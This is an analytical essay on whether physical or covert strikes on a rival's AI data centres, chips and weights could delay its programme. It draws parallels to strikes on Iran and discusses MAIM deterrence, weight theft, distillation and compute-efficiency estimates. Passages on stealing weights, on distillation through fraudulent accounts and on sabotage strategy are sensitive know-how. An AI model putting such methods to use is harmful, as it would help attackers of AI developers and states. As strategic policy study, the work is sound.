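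The death of a leader doesn't necessarily change what a government wants. The first strikes of the 2026 war killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as an Asharq Al-Awsat account of the war notes. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) reported that in July American intelligence analysts thought further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position. By November, Iran had turned down a Russian offer to remove its enriched uranium. Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026) reported that Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said not a particle of it would leave the country.

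## Which parts of an AI capability survive an attack on facilities?

An AI developer depends on its data centres much as a nuclear programme depends on its enrichment plants, but the models it makes there are easier to protect from an attack than enriched uranium. Iran had one stock of uranium and had to hide or move every kilogram. A developer can copy a finished model in hours and keep the original.

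A developer trains a large model by running a program on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The program adjusts billions of weights until the model does well on its training data. Using the finished model also takes chips, and more use takes more chips.

### The parts and how to replace them

The times below are rough judgements for a developer that has money and keeps backups.

| Part | How the developer replaces it | Time | Does destroying one site remove it? |
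|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Restores a copy | Hours or days | Only if no copy exists elsewhere |
| Algorithms and training methods | Restores the code, asks the staff | Days or weeks | No |
| Training data | Restores a copy, or collects it again | Days, or many months | Only if no copy exists elsewhere |
| Skilled staff | Hires and trains others | Years | Only if they die or disperse |
| Data centres and chips | Rents, buys or rebuilds | Weeks to years, depending on chip supply | Yes |
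| Power supply | Repairs it, brings in generators or moves | Weeks to years | Yes |
| Chip factories | Builds new ones, or buys abroad | Several years | Yes |

DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they fit on a portable drive and take about an hour and a half to send over a one-gigabit connection. An attacker has to find every copy to eliminate such a model, and a developer that expects an attack will probably hide a copy.

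Training methods are even harder to destroy. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, points out that these methods exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. It lists 44 ways an outsider could obtain them, including through casual conversations and conference talks. The weights also reveal some of the methods used to train them.

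Good training data costs a lot to produce but little to copy. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post from a group that tracks trends in AI, suggests that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress has come from better data. It reports that Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including simulated tasks on which models can practise.

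The loss of staff is harder to judge. Nuclear weapons designers rely on tacit knowledge, and AI laboratories have some too. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said many new ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones. A laboratory's experienced staff know which ideas worked at scale, and finding that out took a lot of computing. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the most valuable insights as compact and easy to pass on, which suggests that a new team could learn them faster than it could learn to design a warhead. A surviving model might also do some of the lost engineers' work, if there are chips to run it.

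The main loss in a strike is the chips. Elon Musk's company xAI said it installed 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, but it started with an empty factory building and could buy the chips. A developer under export controls may wait much longer. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a leading model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000, according to leaked remarks reported in July 2026 in Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. He expected the shortage to last at least three years.

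Some of a developer's chips may be in another country. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips that it had either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. An attack on China's data centres would leave chips in Thailand running, and an attack on Thailand would bring another country into the conflict.

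Chip factories take longest to replace. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024. Destroying the factories in Taiwan would slow a rival for years, but it would also cut off almost everyone else's chip supply, probably including the attacker's. A large power transformer may take two years or more to arrive, but a developer can often bring in gas turbines or move its work to another site.

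### Knowledge without the power to use it

A model's weights are easy to copy and hide, but running many copies of the model, or training its successor, takes a large number of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that a state's power will depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them.

Suppose that eight chips can run enough copies of a model to do the work of 50 engineers, a made-up figure. A state with 100,000 chips then has the equivalent of 625,000 extra engineers. A thief with a perfect copy of the model but only 1,000 chips has the equivalent of 6,250, or 1% as many.

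An attack can leave a rival in the position of a thief who has copied a model but lacks the chips to run it at scale. If the attack destroys 90% of the rival's chips, the rival keeps its model but loses 90% of the work the model could do. If the rival's odds in a war depend on the amount of that work, the attack has postponed the power shift even though no knowledge was lost.

A state may need only a few chips, not 100,000, to have a model find one serious flaw in an enemy's software or design one dangerous pathogen. Attacking facilities then does little good, because the rival can run a copy of the model on a hidden server.

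### Theft

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identified 38 ways to attack weights and set out five levels of security against them, the highest of which is meant to stop the most capable states. It warned that developers would have to invest far more in security than they were on course to. A thief who steals the weights gets the product of the spending on data, methods and computing without having to repeat the work.

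Two years later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) described a data centre that would run finished models at the highest security level. Its design uses links that carry data in only one direction, software that never changes and tight limits on who can enter. RAND thinks developers could build such a centre today with proven technology, but recommends it mainly for national security and emergency work because the restrictions make it unsuitable for most other uses. A company that sells a model to the public can't isolate it in this way.

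Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, judge that China could very likely steal an American model, although they add that AI could change the balance between hackers and defenders. This is an opinion about capability and doesn't show that a theft has happened. There are known cases of leaks and stolen methods. In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software Google uses to train and run its models.

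Every extra copy a developer keeps gives a thief another chance, but if it keeps only one, in a well-guarded building, an attacker can destroy it in a single raid. The developer can solve most of this problem at little cost by storing an encrypted copy in a distant vault. An attacker would therefore be unwise to assume that strict security had left the rival with only one copy.

### Training on a rival's answers

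A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, it puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took only 3% as much computing to train.

American companies say that Chinese companies distill their models on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, senior American officials called the practice stealing. But Transformer points out that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own work.

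Answers that show a model's step-by-step reasoning are especially useful for distillation. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports a claim by the security company Xint that a flaw in OpenAI's systems let researchers move these reasoning traces between models, which could make distillation cheaper.

Distillation can survive an attack on the rival's data centres, since the model that gives the answers is somewhere else. If that model belongs to the attacker, however, the attacker can restrict access to it without using force. Anthropic, for example, has reportedly cut off OpenAI's employees from Claude. Distillation also mainly helps a developer catch up, because the student model learns from what the teacher can already do. A state that relied on distilling American models would find it hard to overtake the United States that way, so its rise gives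 an American government less reason for preventive war than the pace of its progress might suggest.

### How fast does the compute requirement fall?

The number of chips a rival needs to train a model of a given ability falls each year as methods and data improve. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI's researchers, covering 2012 to 2023, put the fall in computing needed at about threefold a year, halving the requirement every eight months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at this rate, a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. Chips' performance per dollar also improves about 1.3 times each year, which helps a developer that can buy new ones.

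Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, find a faster fall. They first combine the results of 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of ability. They then assume that ability C depends on training compute F as

C = k × ln(F) + b,

where b stands for the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compare models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe. This gives a k of 0.168, and b rises by 0.297 a year among leading models. A model of fixed ability therefore needs less compute each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

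The weak point of the estimate is k, which comes from only twelve models in three versions of LLaMA. The estimate is 4× a year if k comes from LLaMA 2 alone and 20× if it comes from LLaMA 3.1 alone. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1× to 50×. They get 9× when they count only models with the best methods at each date, whatever their ability.

In the same month, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gave a higher estimate. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours international limits on AI. The paper uses a simpler method. For each level of ability, it finds the models that reached that level with the least training compute so far, and draws a line through them to see how fast the compute needed fell between 2023 and 2025. The average across levels is about 60× a year, and the median is 16×. Taking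 other evidence into account, the author expects about 20×, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2× and 200×.

A critic objected that the method gave results ranging from about 2× to almost 30,000× for different levels, and suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, caused the high figures. MIRI's author removed both and still got an average of 44× and a median of 16×, and the critic withdrew that part of the objection. The method is still open to doubt because developers increasingly tune models to do well on well-known tests, and because newer models do more of their computation when someone uses them, which makes their training appear to need less computing.

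The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI measures catching up, so it includes the help developers get from stronger existing models. Ho and colleagues exclude models they know to be distilled, because they want to know how much frontier progress comes from better methods. A rival rebuilding after an attack is catching up and can use its own saved model as a teacher, so MIRI's measure is closer to what an attacker needs to know, though its data are noisier. Epoch AI's best guess, from early 2026, is 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×.

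### What the range means for the delay

Suppose that an attack leaves the rival with a share c of the chips it would need to train a certain model, and that it can't replace the others. If the compute needed for that model falls by a factor g each year, the rival can train it after

T = ln(1/c) / ln(g) years.

The last column uses the running example, with each period lasting a year, and gives the highest cost that the delay would justify if a tenth of the chips survive.

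| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the figure comes from | Delay if 10% of chips survive | Delay if 1% survive | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end for Epoch AI and MIRI | 40 months | 80 months | 0.78 |
| 3× | Estimate for 2012–2023 | 25 months | 50 months | 0.52 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 15 months | 31 months | 0.33 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 12 months | 24 months | 0.26 |
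| 20× | MIRI's overall view | 9 months | 18 months | 0.21 |
| 60× | MIRI's highest average | 7 months | 13 months | 0.15 |

A strike with a cost of 0.5 is barely worthwhile if the number of chips the rival needs falls by 3× a year, and a mistake if it falls by 6×. A war with a cost of 2 would have to delay the rival by 14 years to be justified. Even if the requirement fell by only 3× a year throughout that time, the attacker would have to leave the rival with fewer than one in 4.7 million of the chips it needed.

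These delays apply to a model the rival has not yet trained. If it has trained the model and hidden a copy, the delay lasts only until it finds enough chips to run it. The formula ignores new chips, which would shorten the delay more the faster the rival can rebuild. It also assumes the rival uses every surviving chip for training. If the rival needs half of them to run the models it already has, the delay at 6× grows by about five months.

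The biggest assumption is that the rival needs to reach a fixed level of ability. That fits a fear about a particular weapon, such as a model that can break into military networks. If the gap between the two states matters instead, better methods help the attacker as well. With methods improving 6× a year, a rival with equally good methods but a tenth of the attacker's chips would be about 15 months behind, and would stay behind until it got more chips. DeepSeek's 16,000 chips, for example, are 8% of what Liang said he needed. At 6× a year, they would be enough for the model he had in mind after about 17 months, but by then the best American models would probably be far ahead of that model.

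### Will chips remain the bottleneck?

There is some evidence that algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of chips. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, from a group at MIT, finds that some newer methods save far more computing in large training runs than in small ones. In one comparison that Epoch AI reports, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than its predecessor in a small run and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger. When the MIT group extends its results to the largest training runs of 2025, two such methods account for 91% of all the gains. The paper concludes that progress for small models has been several orders of magnitude smaller than researchers believed.

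This would make an attack more effective than the table suggests. A rival left with few chips would have to train small models, for which methods improve slowly, so the attack would also slow the progress that was supposed to make up for the lost chips. Epoch AI calculates that the MIT results imply gains of about 2.2× a year. At that rate, a rival left with a tenth of its chips would need almost three years to make up the loss, instead of 15 months. But the MIT group tested only small runs and then extrapolated by about five orders of magnitude. It also left out the later stages of training, where much of the recent progress has occurred.

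According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which came out five months earlier, took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. A developer with 1,000 of the chips DeepSeek used could repeat its run in under four months. That estimate leaves out the experiments before the final run, though, and many researchers think Meta's training recipe was unusually wasteful.

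MIRI gives a similar example from Alibaba. Its Qwen3-30B-A3B model appeared seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and did better on tests. Epoch AI reports that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the likely reason. If so, a rival with few chips could keep up more easily by copying the data.

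If AI systems took over AI research, the advantage of having more chips could shrink much faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software, each improvement speeds up the next, and hardware limits stop mattering. A writer for Epoch AI thinks this is possible but expects a shortage of computing power to slow it down, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in a single year at about 15%. Even then, the surviving model would need enough chips to do the research.

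A model that is cheaper to train isn't always cheaper to run. The smaller Qwen model costs more to run than the larger one because it writes much longer answers. A rival could therefore train a strong model on the few chips it had left and still be unable to run many copies of it. Some dangerous tasks wouldn't require many copies. MIRI cites a study in which AI models produced working attacks on software flaws for about $24 each, a price that almost any state could pay after losing nearly all its data centres.

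## How long would attacks hold back a rival's AI programme?

In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that great powers would probably sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects, and that the threat of sabotage could keep any of them from trying to get far ahead. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. Critics doubt that anyone would carry out the threat, or that it would deter a determined rival. Both objections depend partly on how long an attack would delay the rival.

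### The proposal

The proposal is about superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might develop new weapons so quickly that its rivals could no longer defend themselves, even with nuclear arms. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Either danger would give other states a reason to disrupt the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to start with espionage and covert sabotage, and to consider physical attacks or wider hostilities only if those failed.

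They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. A state that is a few months ahead when this begins might soon be far ahead. In the models of preventive war, that leap is the power shift, and the state behind in AI is the declining state.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe sabotage as preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By the usual definitions, sabotage would be a preventive strike.

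Hendrycks and Khoja hope that threats can forestall superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on a more stable arrangement with inspections. The attacks might never have to happen, since the threat of intervention could be enough, according to *AI Safety Newsletter #49* from the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks founded and directs.

### A simulation of attacks on compute

Most of the debate has lacked any estimate of the delay. One simulation calculates how much later the United States or China would reach a given level of AI if an attacker destroyed part of its compute.

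The simulation expresses that level as an amount of "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the methods. If better methods halve the computing needed for a certain result, every chip counts double. Three other inputs drive the results:

- A forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean gives the growth of the world's AI compute.
- Epoch AI's records of large clusters show how that compute is divided between and within countries. The records for China are sparse, so the simulation starts from a separate estimate that China has about 14% of the total. It lowers this to 9% by the time of the attack, on the assumption that the United States will have partly closed off imports, smuggling and remote access.
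- A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how quickly a given amount of compute leads to better methods.

The simulation runs the forecast with and without an attack and compares the dates at which the country reaches the target.

| What the attacker destroys | Effect on the target date |
|---|---|
| 50–90% of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| The supply of new chips | A peak delay nearly ten times longer, but only if the attack comes early |
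| Both | A similar peak, but later attacks remain useful for longer |
| Both, and then 90% of new compute every month | The longest delay |

In the simulation, attacks delay the rival's programme by roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every scenario, even when the attacker keeps destroying new compute.

In the running example, where each period lasts a year, a three-year delay justifies a cost of at most 0.72 and a five-year delay at most 1.08. Both are well below 2, the cost of a war.

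*Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without a simulation. It argues that deterrence could not plausibly halt AI progress permanently, because some of that progress doesn't depend on large clusters, but that even temporarily slowing the most advanced systems could be worthwhile. It also predicts that security around the leading projects will improve as the stakes rise, which would make covert sabotage harder.

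### Why the losses fade

The delay would be short mainly because of growth. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and plans to triple that every year, and an attack destroys 90% of it, leaving 10 units. If the country still adds the 200 units it planned to build over the following year, it ends that year with 210 instead of 300. Under its original plan, it would have reached 210 about four months earlier.

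The table repeats this calculation for two growth rates. The figures are illustrative and don't come from the simulation.

| Planned growth in compute | Behind after 1 year, one attack | Behind after 2 years, one attack | Behind if the attacker also destroys 90% of all new compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 10 months | 4 months | 40 months |
| 3× a year | 4 months | 1 month | 25 months |

A single attack matters less every year, because the country's new compute soon far exceeds what the attacker destroyed. If the attacker also destroys nine-tenths of all the compute the country builds afterwards, the country always has a tenth of what it planned, and its lag stays the same for as long as the attacks continue.

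Better methods shorten the lag further. If the compute needed for a given result also falls by two-thirds each year, however many chips are destroyed, the 40-month lag in the last column falls to 15 months and the 25-month lag to 13. An attacker can't undo improvements that the rival's researchers have already made, and the researchers can keep experimenting with the chips they have left.

Late attacks achieve little in the simulation. By the last year before superintelligence, the country has already installed most of the chips it needs, so cutting off the supply of new ones makes less difference. The simulation also assumes that AI systems will by then be improving AI methods very quickly. An early attack would cause a longer delay, but few governments would risk a war at that stage, when there is little evidence that the rival is close to anything dangerous.

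The declining state lost nothing by waiting when its rival's odds jumped on a known date. With AI, each year of waiting gives a government better evidence but shortens the delay an attack would cause.

### Pooling what survives

A government can also redirect its surviving chips to its leading AI company. In one version of the simulation, that company gets nine-tenths of the country's remaining compute, and of everything built later, and uses all of it for research. This almost cancels the delay from a single attack on both existing compute and the supply of new chips. If the attacker hits only the supply, the company can end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack.

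As a rough example, suppose the leading company has a quarter of the country's compute and uses 37% of that, the simulation's starting share, to serve customers. That leaves about 16% of the national total for research. If an attack destroys 80% of the country's compute and the government gives the company nine-tenths of the rest, the company has 18% of the old total for research, slightly more than before.

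If an attack leads a government to pool its compute, that counts against attacking only if the government would not have pooled it anyway. The simulation's author expects governments to nationalise compute for the same reasons that would lead a rival to attack, such as fear of falling behind. If the United States was going to pool its compute within a year, an attack would only bring this forward, and much of the original delay would remain.

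The author also doubts that the time gained would be useful. An attacked government would probably move its projects into protected facilities under military control and concentrate on capabilities that could defeat the attacker. An attacker that wanted time for safety research would therefore have pushed its rival towards secrecy and haste. It would also have given the rival a reason to use superintelligence against it if the rival got there first, which may be the very outcome the attack was meant to prevent.

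### What the simulation leaves out

The defender in the simulation keeps building on schedule regardless of the attacks. In reality, private investors and insurers might abandon data centres that another country was bombing. If new building fell by half in the example with threefold growth, after a year the country would be 11 months behind instead of four. The government could pay for construction instead, and probably would if it thought its data centres were important enough for a rival to attack.

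The delay depends just as much on the growth forecast. Limits on electricity or chip production could slow the expansion, and then a country would take longer to replace what it had lost. The simulation also assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally. If the MIT group is right that they don't, the delay would be longer than in the simulation.

A weaker feedback loop between AI and AI research would lengthen the delay too, because the rival would have to make up more of the loss with new chips. But it would also make the power shift smaller or more gradual, so there would be less to gain from postponing it.

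The simulation assumes that the attack succeeds. The author thinks an attacker would have to hit at least several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country, and that China would find this much harder than the United States would. China also relies on imported chips, so attacking the American supply chain would slow its own expansion.

The simulation covers only the destruction of compute. Covert sabotage might also cause delay by leaving a government unsure whether it can trust its own models for military work, an argument that *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (Delaney, 2025) includes in its review of the debate. Such doubt could delay the use of a finished model, whereas destroying compute slows training. Nobody seems to have estimated how long the doubt would last.

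### Would anyone carry out the threat?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr dated 13 March 2025, was one of the first critical responses. Mazarr has since summarised and extended the criticism in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He says that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. He also thinks that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. He fears that both sides would watch each other with something close to paranoia and that one of them would eventually misread what it saw.

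Wildeford and Delaney compare the proposal with nuclear deterrence, in which an attack is easy to see coming, the victim can almost certainly hit back, and everyone understands this in advance. None of this is clearly true of sabotage against AI. They add that a government could deter the sabotage itself. They take the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review to mean that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war.

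Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are holding MAIM to the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence works by retaliation, but sabotage works by disrupting a project, whether or not the victim knows who did it. They add that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. As for the objection that attacking a data centre is unthinkable, they note that Mutual Assured Destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

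Their reply works best for covert sabotage. A hidden attacker has little to fear, so even a short delay could be worthwhile. But the longest delays in the simulation come from large and repeated destruction, which no government could carry out in secret, so the attacker would have to consider how the victim might respond.

In the running example, suppose an attack reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.2 and delays the rival by three years, which is worth 0.72 to the attacker. If the attack might also start a war that reduces the payoff by a further 2, it is worthwhile only if the risk of war is below about 26%. If the war would leave the attacker with nothing, the limit is about 9%. The rival can therefore make the threat of attack less credible by convincing the attacker that retaliation is likely. Wildeford and Delaney mention this as an alternative for the United States, which could commit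 itself to massive retaliation and protect its AI projects, though they call the strategy risky.

A government willing to attack would still have to know when to do it. The critics point out that AI progress has no obvious threshold, so a state could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a large number of AI systems doing research without people would be a clear enough signal, and that deterrence can work without precise limits. For example, they say, no rival has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

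David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that an intelligence recursion might be over in days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. That would probably leave time for an attack, but by the time rivals were sure of the recursion it would be well under way, which is when an attack achieves least on the simulation's figures. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could use inspections to agree on earlier limits with a wider margin of safety. An attack would then also achieve more if one side broke the agreement.

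### Can a threat of delay deter?

Rehman and colleagues doubt that even a credible threat of attack would work, because a state that halts its own programme loses roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well carry on and hope that no attack comes. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis also doubts that sabotage can deny a rival its progress.

This objection overlooks what the programme costs. As Debs and Monteiro found for visible investments in weapons, a government has no reason to pay for a programme that an attack would certainly end. The objection is much stronger if an attack only causes a delay, because the government still gets the benefit later.

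In the running example, the power shift is worth 2.64 to the rising state. If an attack postpones it by three years, it is still worth 0.9³ × 2.64 = 1.92, so the rising state would go ahead despite the threat if its programme costs 1. Delay alone would deter it only if the delay lasted more than nine years. But a three-year delay would be enough if the attack also did the rising state more than 0.92 of other damage, such as harm to its wider economy.

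A threat can therefore deter even if the attack would only postpone the rise, but the shorter the delay, the more the threat has to rely on other harm. It then depends less on deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that it won't get what it wants, and more on deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that the harm will be too great. MIRI notes that the proposal moves from denial to punishment when it includes wider hostilities among the possible responses. Punishment also hurts the attacker more and is more likely to lead to war.

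A close race makes a short delay much more threatening. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney thought China was only about six months behind the United States. If the first state to reach superintelligence gains a lasting advantage, a one-year delay could let the leader's rival get there first. The threat of such a delay would leave the leader little reason to race, even if it could rebuild everything the attacker destroyed. To make this threat, though, the attacker would have to keep racing, and Delaney expects that to provoke American escalation. He thinks that a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown.

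Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threats would be useful even against a rival determined to keep racing. The rival might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack, and it would have to divert money from research to protecting its projects. If it went ahead anyway, other states would at least know what it intended. These benefits seem real, but the simulation suggests that the same pressure could lead the rival's government to pool its compute and give its leading project more than it had before.

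### How likely is a slowdown?

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. He uses China as the attacker and the United States as the leader, although the roles could be reversed.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% |
| China then attacks and delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
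| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% |
| All three | about 25% |

These are one researcher's judgements, and the threshold for the second claim is fairly low. A six-month delay justifies only very small losses, so an attack could meet the threshold and still be a mistake.

The figures also imply a chance of about 17% that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which amounts to 40% of the cases in which China attacks. Refusing to back down might just mean rebuilding and racing on. But if two-thirds of the refusals ended in war, the risk of war after an attack would be about 27%, slightly above the level at which a three-year delay stopped being worthwhile. Delaney recognises that China will be less inclined to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

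### Should AI projects be easy to attack?

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. If each side can disrupt the other's projects, neither can secretly rush to gain dominance, and both have a reason to accept inspections. The arrangement depends on attacks causing a substantial delay, so anything that helps a rival recover faster weakens it.

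Mazarr proposes almost the opposite. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States to disperse, duplicate and protect its own so that an attack would achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, to deter conflict without disrupting technological progress.

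The disagreement comes partly from different views of the shift. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, through many small advances in different fields, with no single moment at which one state could impose its will on the others. If so, the shift Δ is small at any given time, and a state loses little by letting its rival protect itself. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. If they are right, a rival with well-protected data centres could become impossible to stop, and states that saw it building that protection might attack first.

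## Can repeated strikes do what one war cannot?

A government that can't end its rival's rise may still be able to attack each time the rival recovers. On 9 July 2025, two weeks after Israel's 12-day war with Iran, Israeli defence minister Israel Katz called for an "enforcement plan" to keep Iran from rebuilding what it had lost. Ben Menachem reported in *Israel prepares enforcement strategy to eliminate Iranian threat* that Israel was preparing to strike Iranian nuclear and missile sites whenever Iran tried to restore them.

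### What striking forever costs

Suppose that each strike costs the attacker k and holds the rival back for T periods, and that the attacker strikes again as soon as the delay runs out. The first strike costs k. The next is T periods away, so it costs only δᵀk in today's terms, the one after that costs δ²ᵀk, and so on without end. The whole series adds up to

k / (1 − δᵀ).

In exchange, the declining state keeps the old balance of power forever, which in the running example is worth 2.64 more than letting the rival rise. If each strike costs 0.5 and delays the rival's rise by four periods, the total cost is about 1.45, and the declining state ends up 1.19 better off. With these numbers, repeated strikes are better than a single war that froze the balance for good, which would cost 2 and leave the state only 0.64 better off.

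The policy of repeated strikes is worthwhile if k / (1 − δᵀ) is less than 2.64, which is equivalent to the condition for a single strike, k < (1 − δᵀ) × 2.64. The conditions match because every recovery returns the attacker to its starting position, so if the first strike was worthwhile, the second will be too. If a single strike isn't worthwhile, repeating it only increases the loss.

| Cost of each strike | Periods gained by each | Result of striking once | Total cost of striking forever | Result of striking forever |
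|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | +0.41 | 1.45 | +1.19 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.00 | 2.63 | +0.01 |
| 1 | 4 | −0.09 | 2.91 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.28 | 3.69 | −1.05 |
| 0.1 | 1 | +0.16 | 1.00 | +1.64 |

Small, frequent strikes do well in the last row, but the shorter the interval between strikes, the less each one can cost and still be worthwhile. In the simulation of attacks on AI compute, the attacker who achieved the longest delay destroyed nine-tenths of new compute every month. If a period is a year and each attack adds a month of delay, an attack is worth at most 0.023, less than a twentieth of what the strikes in the first row cost. Each monthly attack on the data centres of a nuclear-armed country would almost certainly cost more than that.

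Every strike also carries some risk of a wider war. If that risk is 5% per strike and a war would cost 2, the risk adds 0.1 to k and raises the total cost of the policy in the first row from 1.45 to 1.74. The policy is still worthwhile, but the chance of at least one such war over forty periods is about 40%.

A losing first strike can make sense if it lowers the cost of later ones. Suppose the first strike costs 1 because the attacker has to destroy the rival's air defences, and later strikes cost only 0.3. If each strike delays the rival by four periods, the first loses 0.09 by itself, but the whole series gains 1.07. The damage to Iran's air defences is valuable in this way only to a government that intends to strike again. Ben Menachem's sources said within weeks of the 12-day war that Iran was already working to rebuild those defences.

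### How the target adapts

These sums assume that k and T never change, but a rival that expects another strike will try to change both. Suppose that after the first strike it spreads its equipment over more sites and puts the most valuable parts underground, so that a second strike costs 1 and buys only three periods. Those periods are worth about 0.72, less than the strike costs, so the attacker stops after the first strike. The policy is then worth 0.41 instead of 1.19.

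The rival's surviving knowledge could weaken the policy more gradually, because engineers who have built a plant once should be quicker the second time. If the cost of a strike stays at 0.5 but each recovery takes a quarter less time than the last, the attacker strikes three times and delays the rival by a little over nine periods in total before giving up. The whole effort is worth 0.58, about half what the attacker would expect if it assumed every delay would last as long as the first.

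Iran's missile forces show how short T can be for equipment that a country already knows how to mass-produce. In November 2025, less than six months after the June war, Israeli officials believed that Iran had rebuilt most of its arsenal, according to JNS's *Iran's missile arsenal already approaching pre-June levels*. After the much heavier attacks of 2026, an Israeli military official said that Iran still had the expertise to rebuild much of its military infrastructure, according to Solmaz (2026), *Iran rapidly rebuilds missile sites, key infrastructure despite months of airstrikes*. Many strikes had only collapsed the entrances to underground bases, so Iran could dig them out and recover the weapons inside. Rebuilding some of the factories that make complex components might still take months.

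An ally can shorten T further by sending replacements. In October 2026, Western officials told Bloomberg that Iran remained well stocked with ballistic and anti-ship missiles and that Russia was reportedly supplying more (Ben Ari, 2026, *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes*). The White House disputed the findings.

Repeated attacks also push a rival underground. After earlier sabotage at Natanz, Iran began building a site under Pickaxe Mountain, less than two kilometres south of the enrichment complex. JNS cites press reports, based on Israeli intelligence, that Iran has since moved thousands of centrifuges to the site. Yossi Kuperwasser, a former head of research in Israeli military intelligence, told JNS that the mountain protects the site well against bombs but not against sabotage from within, which "can also happen 100 meters underground".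 He also thinks Iran has done very little work on its nuclear programme since the strikes.

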